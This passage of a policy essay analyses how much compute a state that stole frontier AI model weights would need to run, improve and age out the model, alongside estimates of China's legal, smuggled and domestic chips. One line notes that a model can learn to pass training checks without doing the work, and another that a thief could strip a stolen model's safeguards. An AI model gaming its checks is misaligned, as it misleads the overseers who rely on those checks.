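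DeepSeek's own history fits this. It trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, according to Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, and later served V3 and R1 on nearly as many. ChinaTalk cites 2.788 million chip-hours for the training run. The service used about 43,500 chip-hours a day, so it passed that total in 64 days. Someone who had stolen V3 and served it on the same scale would have saved about two months' worth of computing. (The run itself is only part of what the model cost, since DeepSeek also needed chips for experiments.)

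Even with a larger model and a larger market, theft saves little computing compared with what it takes to serve users. Training with 10²⁶ operations takes 28 million H100-hours at peak speed, or 56 to 94 million at the 30–50% of peak that Somala gives as typical. At DeepSeek's rate, serving the tokens in China's broader count for June would take 28 million chip-hours a day. By that measure, stealing such a model saves about as much computing as the country's AI services use in two or three days.

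Ord's conclusion depends on whether the extra inference happens during deployment or training. The essay also considers a future in which it happens during training: a model works on a problem at great length, and the laboratory then trains the next model to give an answer of the same quality directly. Those weights would contain the results of much more computation and need little computation to run for what they can do, so a thief would gain more from them. Laboratories probably do some of both, so Ord's argument is strong as a point about mass use but does not show that theft is becoming pointless.

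### Uses that need few tokens

A thief with no interest in mass use needs far fewer chips. A cyber unit might run 1,000 agents around the clock to look for software flaws, each using the coding agent's 7 million tokens a day, for a total of 7 billion. At DeepSeek's rate, 16 chips could process that many tokens, though the stolen model needs more than 16 to fit into memory. On a less efficient set-up like Lambda's, where eight chips handled 32 requests at once, 1,000 simultaneous requests would take 256 chips. Renting 256 chips at the $2 an hour that DeepSeek assumed for each H800 would cost about $12,000 a day, and B200s would cost somewhat more.

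*Why Steal Model Weights?*, a short blog post by Banerjee, takes a similar view of the thief's motives. A country with few chips could not make money by offering a stolen model to the public, because the original developer would undercut it. But it could strip out the safeguards and use the model for surveillance or weapons development. It could also use an unreleased model in its own AI research, which Banerjee considers fairly valuable if the model speeds up that research significantly.

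A few users can still need many tokens. Ord points out that extra inference helps most on long problems whose answers are easy to check. Searching for software flaws is a good example, since an attack either works or fails. By his rule of thumb, using ten times as much inference on a task helps about as much as using five times as much training. An operator could use 1,000 times the usual amount of inference on a few important problems and get results closer to those of a much better model, at least until more inference stops helping. If the cyber unit made 1,000 parallel attempts at each of 1,000 targets, it would be running a million agents, which would take 47,000 chips if each agent wrote 50 tokens a second.

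A thief with 300 chips can use a frontier model to attack a few chosen targets, and chip controls will not prevent this. With 50,000 chips, it could search a large part of the world's software for vulnerabilities at once. The controls can affect how broadly a cyber unit uses the model, and whether an American defender with the same model can search more thoroughly than the thief.

### Compression

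A thief can also run the model on fewer chips by storing each weight with fewer bits. Developers usually train with 8 or 16 bits per weight. According to *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026), existing methods can shrink models to as little as a quarter of their full size and still let them run efficiently. A thief can compress the weights much further to move them, but must restore them before running the model, so the extra compression saves no chips.

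Fourfold compression cuts the number of H100s needed to hold one copy of the two-trillion-parameter model from 50 to 13. The saving is smaller for a large service, because chips of the H100's generation do not calculate any faster with 4-bit numbers than with 8-bit ones, although they have less to read from memory. Developers have also made much of this saving already. DeepSeek ran its 2025 service mostly at 8 bits, which the chip counts in the table reflect, and Moonshot published K3 and DeepSeek published V4 Pro with most of their weights at 4 bits. American laboratories have the same reason to compress the models they serve to customers, so a copy stolen from their servers may already be compressed.

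A thief might instead distil the stolen model into a smaller one, as The Cipher Brief's article suggested. Distillation takes computation, and the smaller model may be less capable than the original.

### Falling costs

The number of chips needed to run a model of a given ability keeps falling, and this is probably the best reply to Ord. Some of the fall comes from software alone. In *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time*, Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026) found that V4 Pro's output on B200s, at 50 tokens a second per user, rose from 300,000 tokens a second per megawatt on the day of release to nearly 500,000 six weeks later. Better model designs also help. According to the Nvidia post that 4o4 AI summarised, V4's design cuts calculation per token by 73% compared with V3.2.

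A thief would not get all of this at once. When V4 Pro came out, AMD's MI355X chip could run it at only one or two tokens a second per user, because the software did not yet support the new design. AMD's engineers took 26 days to make it more than 100 times faster, working on a published model with help from a large community. A stolen model with an unfamiliar design could need similar work, which the thief would have to do in secret.

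Whether efficiency gains weaken chip controls depends on what the United States wants to prevent. If it wants to keep a thief from gaining a fixed ability, such as finding flaws in a certain kind of software, the thief needs fewer chips each year, and any limit on chips eventually stops mattering. If it wants to keep a competitor from catching up, the ratio between the two sides' compute matters. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, argues that a laboratory with a tenth of its rival's compute still has a tenth of it after both adopt the same efficiency improvement. The gap narrows only if the improvement gives the side with less compute a larger gain.

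In *Ban the H20*, Somala estimated that R1 cost about 27 times less to run than OpenAI's comparable o1 model, and reasoned that a 30-fold advantage in efficiency would more than make up for having a fifteenth of the hardware. But such an advantage has to last. DeepSeek published its serving method on 1 March 2025, and LMSYS had an open version of nearly the same speed by 5 May. Somala replies that Chinese laboratories could keep their next discoveries to themselves. American laboratories could do the same, and a stolen model would not include their serving software.

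Cheaper computation does not always mean lower prices for users. 金融界 reports that Chinese model services charged almost twice as much on average in 2026 as in the second half of 2025, while daily token use rose nearly fourfold in six months. Newer models may cost more to run, or demand may have outgrown the supply of chips. In either case, Chinese operators have no obvious spare capacity despite the savings on each token.

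### Where chips set the limit

A small team of spies, hackers or weapons designers needs only tens or hundreds of chips, so chips do not limit it. Even 10,000 agents would need 4,700 chips in the pessimistic case, about 2.6 times what DeepSeek used for its service in early 2025. Premise 4 is close to true for all of these teams.

It fails for a country that wants to use the stolen model in most of its offices, factories and government departments. How badly it fails depends on how many tokens the country's existing chips could produce with the stolen model, which the table leaves out. China already runs hundreds of trillions of tokens a day on its own models, and it could move some of the chips that run them to the stolen model. If the stolen model needed the same computation per token, China could switch over completely without buying more chips. If it needed ten times as much, the same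 chips would produce a tenth of the tokens, and the government would have to decide who got them. The more a frontier model's advantage comes from heavy computation on each task, the less of China's existing use it could replace.

The need for secrecy also limits mass use. Banerjee notes that a developer could train a model to respond to a hidden passphrase, then try the phrase on any suspicious service to check whether it was running a stolen copy. A government that wanted to hide the theft would keep the model from the public, and so would need fewer chips.

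Running a million agents would take 47,000 to 470,000 chips, and this is the hardest case to judge. That range is from under 2% to about 17% of the 2.8 million H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk estimated for the whole country. The state could supply either number by taking chips from other work, but most of the country's chips already have users, and diverting 470,000 would be very disruptive. Research use could start much smaller, because ten thousand copies of a stolen model working as AI researchers would need roughly 500 to 5,000 chips to run, plus more for their experiments.

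## How many chips it takes to improve a stolen model

American laboratories release new models every few months, so a thief who wants to stay near the frontier has to improve the stolen model or use it to train a successor. Depending on the thief's ambition, the training could take anywhere from a couple of hundred chips for an afternoon to several hundred thousand for a year.

### Fine-tuning and continued pre-training

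The improvement that takes the least computation is *fine-tuning*, in which a developer trains finished weights a little further on a small set of examples, such as good answers to questions about one weapon system. Training on a token takes about six operations per weight in use, three times as many as running the model on it, because the program also has to work backwards through the model to adjust the weights.

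Suppose a stolen model has two trillion parameters and uses 110 billion of them per token. Fine-tuning it on a billion tokens, the length of several thousand books, takes 6.6 × 10²⁰ operations. An H100 in a well-run training job does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, or 40% of its peak, so the job takes about 460 chip-hours. The minimum number of chips depends on memory, because the training program stores each weight along with its latest correction and two running averages of past corrections. At 16 bits each, these values fill 16 terabytes, the memory of 200 H100s, which would finish the job in under two and a half hours. The thief has to supply the training examples, and a state has plenty of its own material on the subjects it cares about.

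*Continued pre-training* resumes the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict ordinary text, using new text. It updates the model's knowledge and can add subjects or languages. Training on ten trillion more tokens would take 6.6 × 10²⁴ operations, or about 2,100 H100s running for 90 days. The thief would need that much clean text, and could not learn from the weights how the laboratory chose, filtered and mixed its own. Developers probably continue pre-training their own models too. In a reply on the LessWrong thread *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Vladimir Nesov guesses from the training curves OpenAI and Anthropic have published that both companies keep pre-training existing models.

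### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning usually takes more computing power than fine-tuning and accounts for much of the recent progress. The model gets a problem, such as a program with a failing test, and tries many times to solve it. A checker scores each attempt. The training program then adjusts the weights to make the successful attempts more likely, and the cycle repeats with the slightly changed model.

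The model writes these attempts one token at a time, just as it writes answers for users, so much of the work is inference. Training on a token takes three times as many operations as writing it, but Somala estimates that chips run at about 10% of their full calculation speed when writing and 30–50% when training. Writing a token therefore takes as much chip time as 20 operations per weight at full speed, and training on it takes as much as 12 to 20. If developers trained on every token once, writing would take 50–63% of the chip time. Inference's share is often higher, because developers discard many attempts (if every attempt at a problem fails, the model learns little) and often use another model to score them.

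In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an analysis for Epoch AI, Denain and Wu (2026) similarly assume that chips reach 15–35% of peak speed in pre-training but only 5–20% in reinforcement learning.

This matters for chip controls because a thief can generate attempts independently, on separate groups of chips in different places. It can also use chips such as the H20, which are poorly suited to pre-training.

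The chip time needed depends mostly on the length of the model's attempts at each problem. Suppose the thief gives the stolen model a million problems and has it attempt each one 16 times. At 20,000 tokens per attempt, the model generates 320 billion tokens. At DeepSeek's rate of 1,850 tokens a second for each chip generating output, that takes 48,000 chip-hours, or 480,000 if the stolen model needs ten times as much chip time per token. In the slower case, a thousand chips would finish in 20 days, and might need another 20 days to score the attempts and train the model on them.

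If each attempt is instead a full day's work for a coding agent, at 7 million tokens (most of them reread at each step), the total is 112 trillion tokens. At DeepSeek's combined rate for reading and writing, 2,900 chips would need 90 days to process them. The tenfold case would take 29,000 chips. As laboratories train their models on longer tasks, reinforcement learning can therefore come to use as much compute as pre-training.

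In published figures, the compute used for reinforcement learning has grown relative to pre-training. DeepSeek's 2025 paper on R1 in *Nature* gives 147,000 H800-hours for the reinforcement learning and related steps, or $294,000 at $2 an hour. That was about 5% of what the company had spent training the underlying V3 model. When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it showed a chart with reinforcement learning using about as much compute as pre-training.

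Cursor, which makes a programming tool, went further in March 2026 with Composer 2, a model it built on the published weights of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Lee Robinson, who works at Cursor, said that about a quarter of the compute in the final model came from the Kimi base, which means Cursor used about three times as much compute to improve the model as Moonshot had used to produce it. Cursor used the weights openly, but its technical position was close to a thief's because it started with a strong model that another company had trained.

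### What the weights leave out

Reinforcement learning also needs *training environments*, the sets of tasks, software and automatic checks in which a model practises. A good environment for programming might contain thousands of real projects with reliable tests. If the model can pass the checks without doing the work, it learns to do that instead. The weights don't include these environments, so a thief would have to build its own or steal them separately, although it could have the stolen model write many of them.

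A thief that solved this problem could get a lot out of an ageing model. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's figures on this in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Pre-training loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, before any reinforcement learning. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, a news report on the figures, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's o3 had a worse loss than GPT-4.5 but scored 149, compared with 137 for GPT-4.5.

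*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) combines the results of 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale, which helps convert the Sonnet scores into time. The best models improve by about 0.55 units a year on this scale. The first Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 1.81 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 2.22. The 0.41 difference equals about nine months of progress at the frontier, and Anthropic released the two models eight months apart. So Anthropic kept pace with the frontier over that period with almost no improvement in pre-training loss. A thief with the same skills who stole the first model could perhaps have done the same. But this was early in the use of large-scale reinforcement learning, when the easiest gains were still available.

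### Training data for a successor

A thief can also use the stolen model to write training data for a new one. Chinese companies already do this, which is called distillation, through ordinary customer accounts. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's statement that the Chinese company MiniMax extracted over 13 million exchanges from Claude. A thief who has the weights doesn't need an account that the developer could ban. The thief can also record the model's probabilities for every possible next token, which teach a new model more than the text alone, and read the reasoning that companies usually hide from customers.

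Generating a trillion tokens in 90 days would take 70 chips at DeepSeek's rate, or 700 in the tenfold case. The thief would still have to choose good questions, check the answers and train the successor. Only the training could require a run as large as those American rules were designed to prevent.

### A training run of 10²⁶ operations

The Diffusion Rule set its threshold for controlled weights at 10²⁶ training operations. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, one H100 does 3.1 × 10²¹ in 90 days, so reaching the threshold in that time would take about 32,000 H100s. That is 69 million chip-hours, which would cost about $139 million at $2 an hour.

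For scale, ChinaTalk estimates China's stock at 2.8 million H100-equivalents. Nesov's guesses about two Anthropic models show how larger runs use more chips.

| Training run | H100s for 90 days | Share of 2.8 million |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10²⁵ operations | 3,200 | 0.1% |
| 10²⁶ operations | 32,000 | 1.1% |
| 3 × 10²⁶ (Nesov's guess for Fable 5.0) | 96,000 | 3.4% |
| 1.5 × 10²⁷ (Nesov's guess for a larger successor in 2027) | 480,000 | 17% |

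The shares make training look somewhat easier than it is. A run needs similar chips with fast links between them, but China's stock is a mix of chip types spread over many owners, and some of the Chinese-made chips are hard to train on. Still, a country with around 2.8 million H100-equivalents can find 32,000 suitable ones. So Premise 1, that the controls deny China the compute to train frontier models, is wrong if it refers to a single run of 10²⁶ operations.

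### Why experiments use more compute than the final run

Before a laboratory commits to an expensive training run, it has to find out which changes to the model's design, data and training method are worth including. Many changes that help a small model do nothing for a large one, so researchers retest the promising ones at larger sizes. If a laboratory tries 200 ideas in runs a fiftieth the size of the final one, then repeats the best ten at a fifth of full size, the trials use six times as much compute as the final run, even if nothing goes wrong. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher, on the reason for such trials: "You want to be sure that you've algorithmically got the right thing."

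Denain and Wu compared companies' spending on research compute with the estimated cost of the final runs for their released models. The spending beyond those runs went to experiments, synthetic data, other research and unreleased models.

| Company | Research compute | Period | Share spent on final runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 2024 | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | late 2024 to autumn 2025 | 22.6% |
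| Z.ai | $216 million | mid-2024 to mid-2025 | 12.3% |

The figures for MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers, come from their share offering documents. Denain and Wu had to estimate the size of many of the training runs, so the percentages are rough. They are also percentages of spending, and experiments probably account for a smaller share of the actual computation because they often leave chips idle between runs.

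A 10²⁶ run would have cost about as much as MiniMax spent on all its research compute in a year, so stealing a finished model would save a company of that size an enormous amount. For a leading American laboratory, the same run is a small expense. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, more than half of it on research and development and less than a third on serving customers, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026). At $2 an hour per chip, half of the $8.9 billion would rent about 500,000 H100s for the six months, and a 10²⁶ run would use about 3% of that rented compute. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts the company's compute bill at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter alone.

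A developer's final training runs can use less compute while its research budget grows. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* estimates that OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's final run than for that of its predecessor, GPT-4.5, although the company's yearly spending on research compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion to $9 billion.

Chip controls affect the research needed to improve a model far more than they affect a single training run. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and Anthropic 1.2 million. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and serving users that year, so it had roughly 870,000 for research. To match that, China would have to give one laboratory almost a third of its estimated stock, which also has to serve hundreds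 of millions of users and supply all its other developers. OpenAI's compute also roughly quadrupled in each of 2024 and 2025.

A thief does not need to repeat every experiment, though. Denain and Wu note that a competitor who learns what works could reproduce the results for a fraction of the original cost. If so, companies that are catching up should spend a larger share on final runs. MiniMax fits that pattern but Z.ai does not, and Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the question. The weights contain only part of what the victim learned, and Anthropic also protects the rest. When METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic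 said it was removing information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

### Algorithmic progress

Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress had driven most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish added that many had taken far less, according to the Chinese report *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026). The 10²⁶ figure includes reinforcement learning, as backslashN notes. Nesov replied that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, could have taken more, since the claim covers only "most" models.

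The case for chip controls is weaker if some frontier models take fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, because China has enough chips to train models of that size and its laboratories lack only the method. Stealing the training method might then be more useful than stealing weights, because a thief could use it again for the next model. Commenters in the LessWrong thread drew a similar conclusion about international agreements that rely on monitoring large groups of chips, since frontier training is easier to hide if it takes less compute.

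Kaplan's finding also makes the weights more valuable than premise 2 implies. That premise treats them as the result of a lot of compute, but they are also the result of methods the thief may not know. A Chinese company that could afford a $139 million training run might still be unable to produce a model as good as Anthropic's for that money, but the stolen file would give it Anthropic's model.

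The argument in favour of controls is that laboratories need compute to make algorithmic progress. Kaplan himself calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. McCandlish likewise says it remains an important basis for research, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). One way to put numbers on this comes from Ryan Greenblatt's model of research, which Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses to analyse Anthropic:

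software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Labour includes work by AI systems. By this formula, a laboratory with the same labour as its rival and a tenth of the compute progresses at 0.1^0.45, or about 35%, of its rival's speed. To keep up, it would need 6.6 times as much labour. A stolen model can supply that labour with few chips, but each doubling of labour speeds up progress by only 46%, because more researchers share the same chips for their experiments. The exponents are guesses, and a laboratory whose AI researchers chose much better experiments could progress faster than the formula predicts. Tadepalli concludes that growth in research compute explains much of Anthropic's recent acceleration, that AI itself accounts for less than half of it, and that this supports restricting research compute.

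A shortage of compute can also reduce the value of a stolen method. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many algorithmic improvements help little in small training runs and a lot in large ones. In his hypothetical example, one design makes a run of 10²⁰ operations 1.1 times as efficient but a run of 10²⁵ operations four times as efficient. A thief with little compute would gain less from such a design than the laboratory that found it, and might not see in small tests that it worked.

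Epoch AI has argued that laboratories with little compute have more reason to try risky ideas that could save a lot of it, while a leading laboratory loses much more from a mistake in a very large run. DeepSeek, for example, invented a way of shrinking the KV cache and a form of reinforcement learning that takes less compute. But Epoch also notes that researchers need a lot of compute to test whether such ideas work at scale.

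Chip controls probably do not stop China from training a model with 10²⁶ operations, but they limit how many ideas its laboratories can test, and at what scale. A thief who steals a model's weights benefits from the experiments that went into that model, but still needs chips to run experiments for the next one.

### How fast a stolen model ages

The frontier advances about 0.28 units every half year on the scale that Ho and colleagues built. They fitted a formula relating this scale to the length of tasks that models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. It implies that a model half a year behind the frontier can complete tasks only about a third as long as the best model can. The trend was measured only through late 2025 and may have changed since. According to Radar Digital, METR estimates that OpenAI's pre-training loss has fallen four to ten times as fast since the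 start of 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025, but capabilities have not sped up to match.

A theft also saves less compute as time passes. Ho and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, faster than the fourfold fall in cost that Ord assumed. At that sixfold rate, matching a 10²⁶-operation model takes 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations a year later, or 5,400 H100s for 90 days. After two years it takes about 900 H100s. Efficiency may improve even faster for a laboratory that is catching up. The LessWrong post *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* estimates sixtyfold, though a critic replied that this result depends on models such as Grok 3, whose developers had used unusually large amounts of compute to make up for weak methods. Whatever the rate, Chinese laboratories benefit only from improvements they discover, read about or steal.

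A single theft therefore gives China a better model than its own only temporarily. Lohn estimated that Chinese models trail the best American ones by six months. With that gap, if China stole the best model, used it at once and never improved it, it would draw level on the day of the theft, then fall another month behind each month. After six months, its own laboratories would have caught up with the stolen model. With repeated thefts, the average gap would depend on how often they succeeded.

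| Successful thefts | Average gap to the best model |
| --- | --- |
| None | 6 months |
| One every two years | 5.3 months |
| One a year | 4.5 months |
| One every six months | 3 months |
| One every three months | 1.5 months |

A yearly theft closes only a quarter of the gap on average. To halve the gap, China would need to steal a model every six months. It could steal from different laboratories. Ho and colleagues found that the ten best models were within about 0.2 units of each other, or four months of progress, so a copy from any of several companies would be almost as useful.

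The table also assumes that thieves take the best model the public can use, but laboratories have better ones in-house that could also be stolen. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic's figures include three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026, and that the November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the strongest Claude on sale. A thief who copied Fable 5.2 would therefore already be behind Anthropic's researchers.

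Using the stolen model for research could give China a more lasting gain. If the model doubled the effective research labour of Chinese laboratories for six months, they would end up almost three months further ahead than otherwise, according to the formula Tadepalli uses, and they would keep that progress after the model was obsolete. This is probably an overestimate, because China's own models already do some of the same work, and a model six months better would not double the total. American laboratories would also be using their own models for research, with more chips for experiments.

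A thief who steals a series of models also has to improve each one separately, because changes to one set of weights do not carry over to the next model. The thief can reuse the training environments and data. A thousand chips could redo the reinforcement learning in a few weeks if the tasks are short. For day-long agent tasks and a model that takes a lot of compute to run, the same work could take 29,000 chips three months, which is half the time between thefts in a six-month cycle.

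## Chips China has bought, stockpiled and smuggled

A Chinese thief could use roughly 0.9 to 1.1 million H100-equivalents of foreign-made AI chips inside China. Chinese companies bought a little under half a million of them legally and smuggled in the rest. ChinaTalk estimated a total of 2.8 million for the whole country, which also includes Chinese-made chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

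### How analysts count China's chips

In spring 2026, two ChinaTalk analysts estimated the total by different methods and compared results only after both had finished. Aqib Zakaria counted the supply, converting each type of chip into H100-equivalents and adding ChinaTalk's estimates of smuggling and renting.

| Source | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bought legally from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
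| Smuggled | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Made in China | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The legal purchases are the most certain part of the total, because the sellers are public companies that report their revenue. Zakaria calls the rented chips the most uncertain part, and the smuggled ones are nearly as hard to count. The total also includes chips that have since burned out, and it is calculated as if Chinese chips run at their advertised speeds.

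Zakaria's three categories inside China add up to the equivalent of 1.8 million H100s. As a rough check, a reader's comment under the article cites a speech on a Chinese government website that put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops (1.59 × 10²¹ operations a second) at the end of 2025. That equals about 1.6 million H100s if it refers to operations on 16-bit numbers.

Nick Corvino worked from demand instead. Corvino's article for ChinaTalk, which quotes the supply total as 2.7 million, estimates that China's AI services keep the equivalent of 237,000 H100s busy at any moment. Chips that serve users sit partly idle at night and between requests, so Corvino assumed 55% use, which implies 431,000 installed chips. Another 128,000 for training brings the total to about 560,000. Corvino then assumed that only 20% of all the chips China has ever acquired are working at a given moment,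 because many are in transit, newly installed or waiting between training runs:

560,000 ÷ 0.20 = 2.8 million.

The last step divides by 20%, which multiplies the answer by five. The 20% figure comes from conversations and a commonly proposed range. At 10% the total would be 5.6 million, and at 30% it would be 1.9 million. Corvino points out that both analysts may be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out. The match between their totals is therefore weak evidence for either. The demand estimate's firmer result is its minimum of about 560,000 chips, though that also depends on guesses about business and government use.

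American totals are several times larger. ChinaTalk cites an Epoch AI estimate that the leading chip designers have sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* page, 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including China's own chips. Those shares of 20 million would be about 14 million for the United States and 2 million for China. American companies also own chips in other countries. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held an estimated 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

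### Chips bought before the rules tightened

Until October 2022, Chinese companies could buy the best chips Nvidia made. ChinaTalk estimates that they bought about 198,000 A100s, the generation before the H100. High-Flyer, the investment firm behind DeepSeek, had more than 10,000 of them by mid-2022, according to a Financial Times report cited in CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. Ten thousand A100s are about as fast as 3,200 H100s, enough for a training run of 10²⁵ operations in 90 days.

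The October 2022 rules restricted only chips that combined a high calculation speed with fast links to other chips, so Nvidia sold China the A800 and H800, which had slower links. By the time BIS restricted these too, a year later, Chinese companies had bought roughly 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s. Each delay like this added chips to China's stock that later rules could not remove.

ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies bought 1.5 million H20s, Nvidia's next chip for China, before April 2025, and counts them as 224,000 H100-equivalents. That conversion is reasonable for training but too low for inference, where an H20 did a quarter to a third of an H100's work in LMSYS's tests. At that rate, 1.5 million H20s could serve about as many users as 380,000 to 490,000 H100s, so the legal stock is larger for inference than the table suggests.

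In April 2025 the Commerce Department restricted the H20, and Nvidia took a $5.5 billion write-off. The department reversed the decision in July. According to Brookings' *Ball game's over*, Nvidia sold no H20s after that because Chinese authorities told companies not to buy them, and Nvidia stopped making the chip. From then on, China's policy limited its legal chip supply at least as much as U.S. policy did.

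### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (April 2026) is the most detailed public estimate of smuggling. It puts the total through the end of 2025 at 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch estimated the same flow of chips both where it starts and where it ends.

Epoch listed the cases in which prosecutors or journalists had alleged that chips left the legal supply chain and went to China. These cases involve about 157,000 chips, with the computing power of about 282,000 H100s. Two cases account for nine-tenths of that computing power. In one, US prosecutors accused employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia servers through a front company. The other concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found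 about 86,000 when it checked the company's sites. Epoch treated the remaining 50,000 or so as possibly diverted.

Courts have not tested most of these allegations, and some of the chips may never have reached China. The Supermicro indictment explicitly traces only $510 million worth of servers there, though other passages imply that most of the rest went too. Epoch discounted the cases for this reason, then scaled the result up to account for undetected smuggling. Its central assumption was that investigators had found about a quarter of the smuggling, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. This assumption affects the estimate more than any other. Before any discount, the alleged 282,000 would imply a total of about 350,000 if investigators had found 80% of the smuggling, and 2.8 million if they had found 10%.

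At the Chinese end, Epoch multiplied the number of dealers by the number of chips each sold. Selling restricted chips is legal inside China, so dealers talk to reporters fairly freely, and in 2024 journalists found 70 to 100 of them. Epoch assumed most sold about 200 to 12,000 chips a year, and added an allowance for buyers who bypassed dealers. This method gave a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 530,000 from the export end. Epoch combined the two estimates, giving more weight to the export end because its cases include specific quantities.

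By Epoch's median estimate, smuggled chips make up about a third of the compute inside China. Epoch's estimate is higher than ChinaTalk's 452,000 mainly because Epoch assumed that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200. A B200 counts as about 2.5 H100s. ChinaTalk had already raised its median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 after the Supermicro case became public. Public estimates may well rise again when prosecutors announce the next large case.

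Trade statistics give some independent support. In September 2026 Epoch AI compared customs records for 2024 and 2025 and found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the value per unit of compute in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents, a little over a quarter of Epoch's median of 660,000. The records do not show which chips the servers contained, and two countries' figures can differ for reasons other than smuggling, such as goods passing through Hong Kong. The difference also probably overlaps with cases Epoch had already counted, so it should not be added to the 660,000.

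Smuggling has continued in 2026. In June, Malaysian customs officers at Kuala Lumpur airport seized 72 servers worth $13 million that were falsely declared as computer components, according to OECD's *Malaysia Seizes $13M in Smuggled AI Chips at Kuala Lumpur Airport* (2026). Officials said only that the shipment was bound for another Asian country. According to a September report by C4ADS (2026), a Washington organisation that investigates illicit networks, smuggling routes through university purchases and Southeast Asian middlemen are still active. Nobody has yet published an estimate of how many chips were smuggled into China in 2026.

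### The H200 licences

In January 2026, the Trump administration opened a legal route for a much better chip, the H200, when BIS moved it to case-by-case review. *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, explains that a separate 25% import tariff works as an export fee, because chips bound for China have to go through the United States for independent testing and incur the tariff on the way. Buyers must also accept security checks and a ban on military use.

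BIS capped shipments of each chip to China at half the quantity sold to American customers. *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites a CNAS estimate that Nvidia had sold about 2 million H200s in the United States. On that estimate, the cap would allow about a million H200s into China, roughly doubling the country's stock of foreign-made compute.

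Very few of those chips have arrived. BNN Bloomberg's *Nvidia must live with guardrails around its AI chip sales to China* (2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told a hearing in February that Nvidia "must live with" the detailed licence terms. On 17 March Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that both governments had given the necessary approvals and that production was restarting. But on 22 April Lutnick told a Senate subcommittee that Nvidia had exported none of the chips. Senator Chris Coons wrote to Lutnick about the apparent contradiction, according to his office's *Senator Coons investigates Commerce Secretary Lutnick's statements on Nvidia H200 chip exports* (2026).

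Lutnick said Washington had issued licences for the H200 but Beijing had not let companies use them. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Secretary says Nvidia still hasn't sold any H200 AI GPUs* quotes him as saying Chinese leaders wanted to "keep their investment focused on their own domestic industry". The Standard's *Nvidia has not yet sold its H200 AI chips to China* adds that disputes over terms in both countries had held up shipments. On 14 July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, confirmed at a congressional hearing that Chinese firms had bought some H200s. He did not say how many, but spoke of "very few shipments", according to FDD's *Even Limited Sales of High-End Chips to Chinese Buyers* (2026).

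### What Nvidia shipped in the first half of 2026

These statements seem to conflict with a count by the market research firm IDC, which found that Nvidia shipped 678,000 AI accelerators in China between January and June 2026, down 44% from a year earlier. TechNode's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) summarises a Reuters report on the count.

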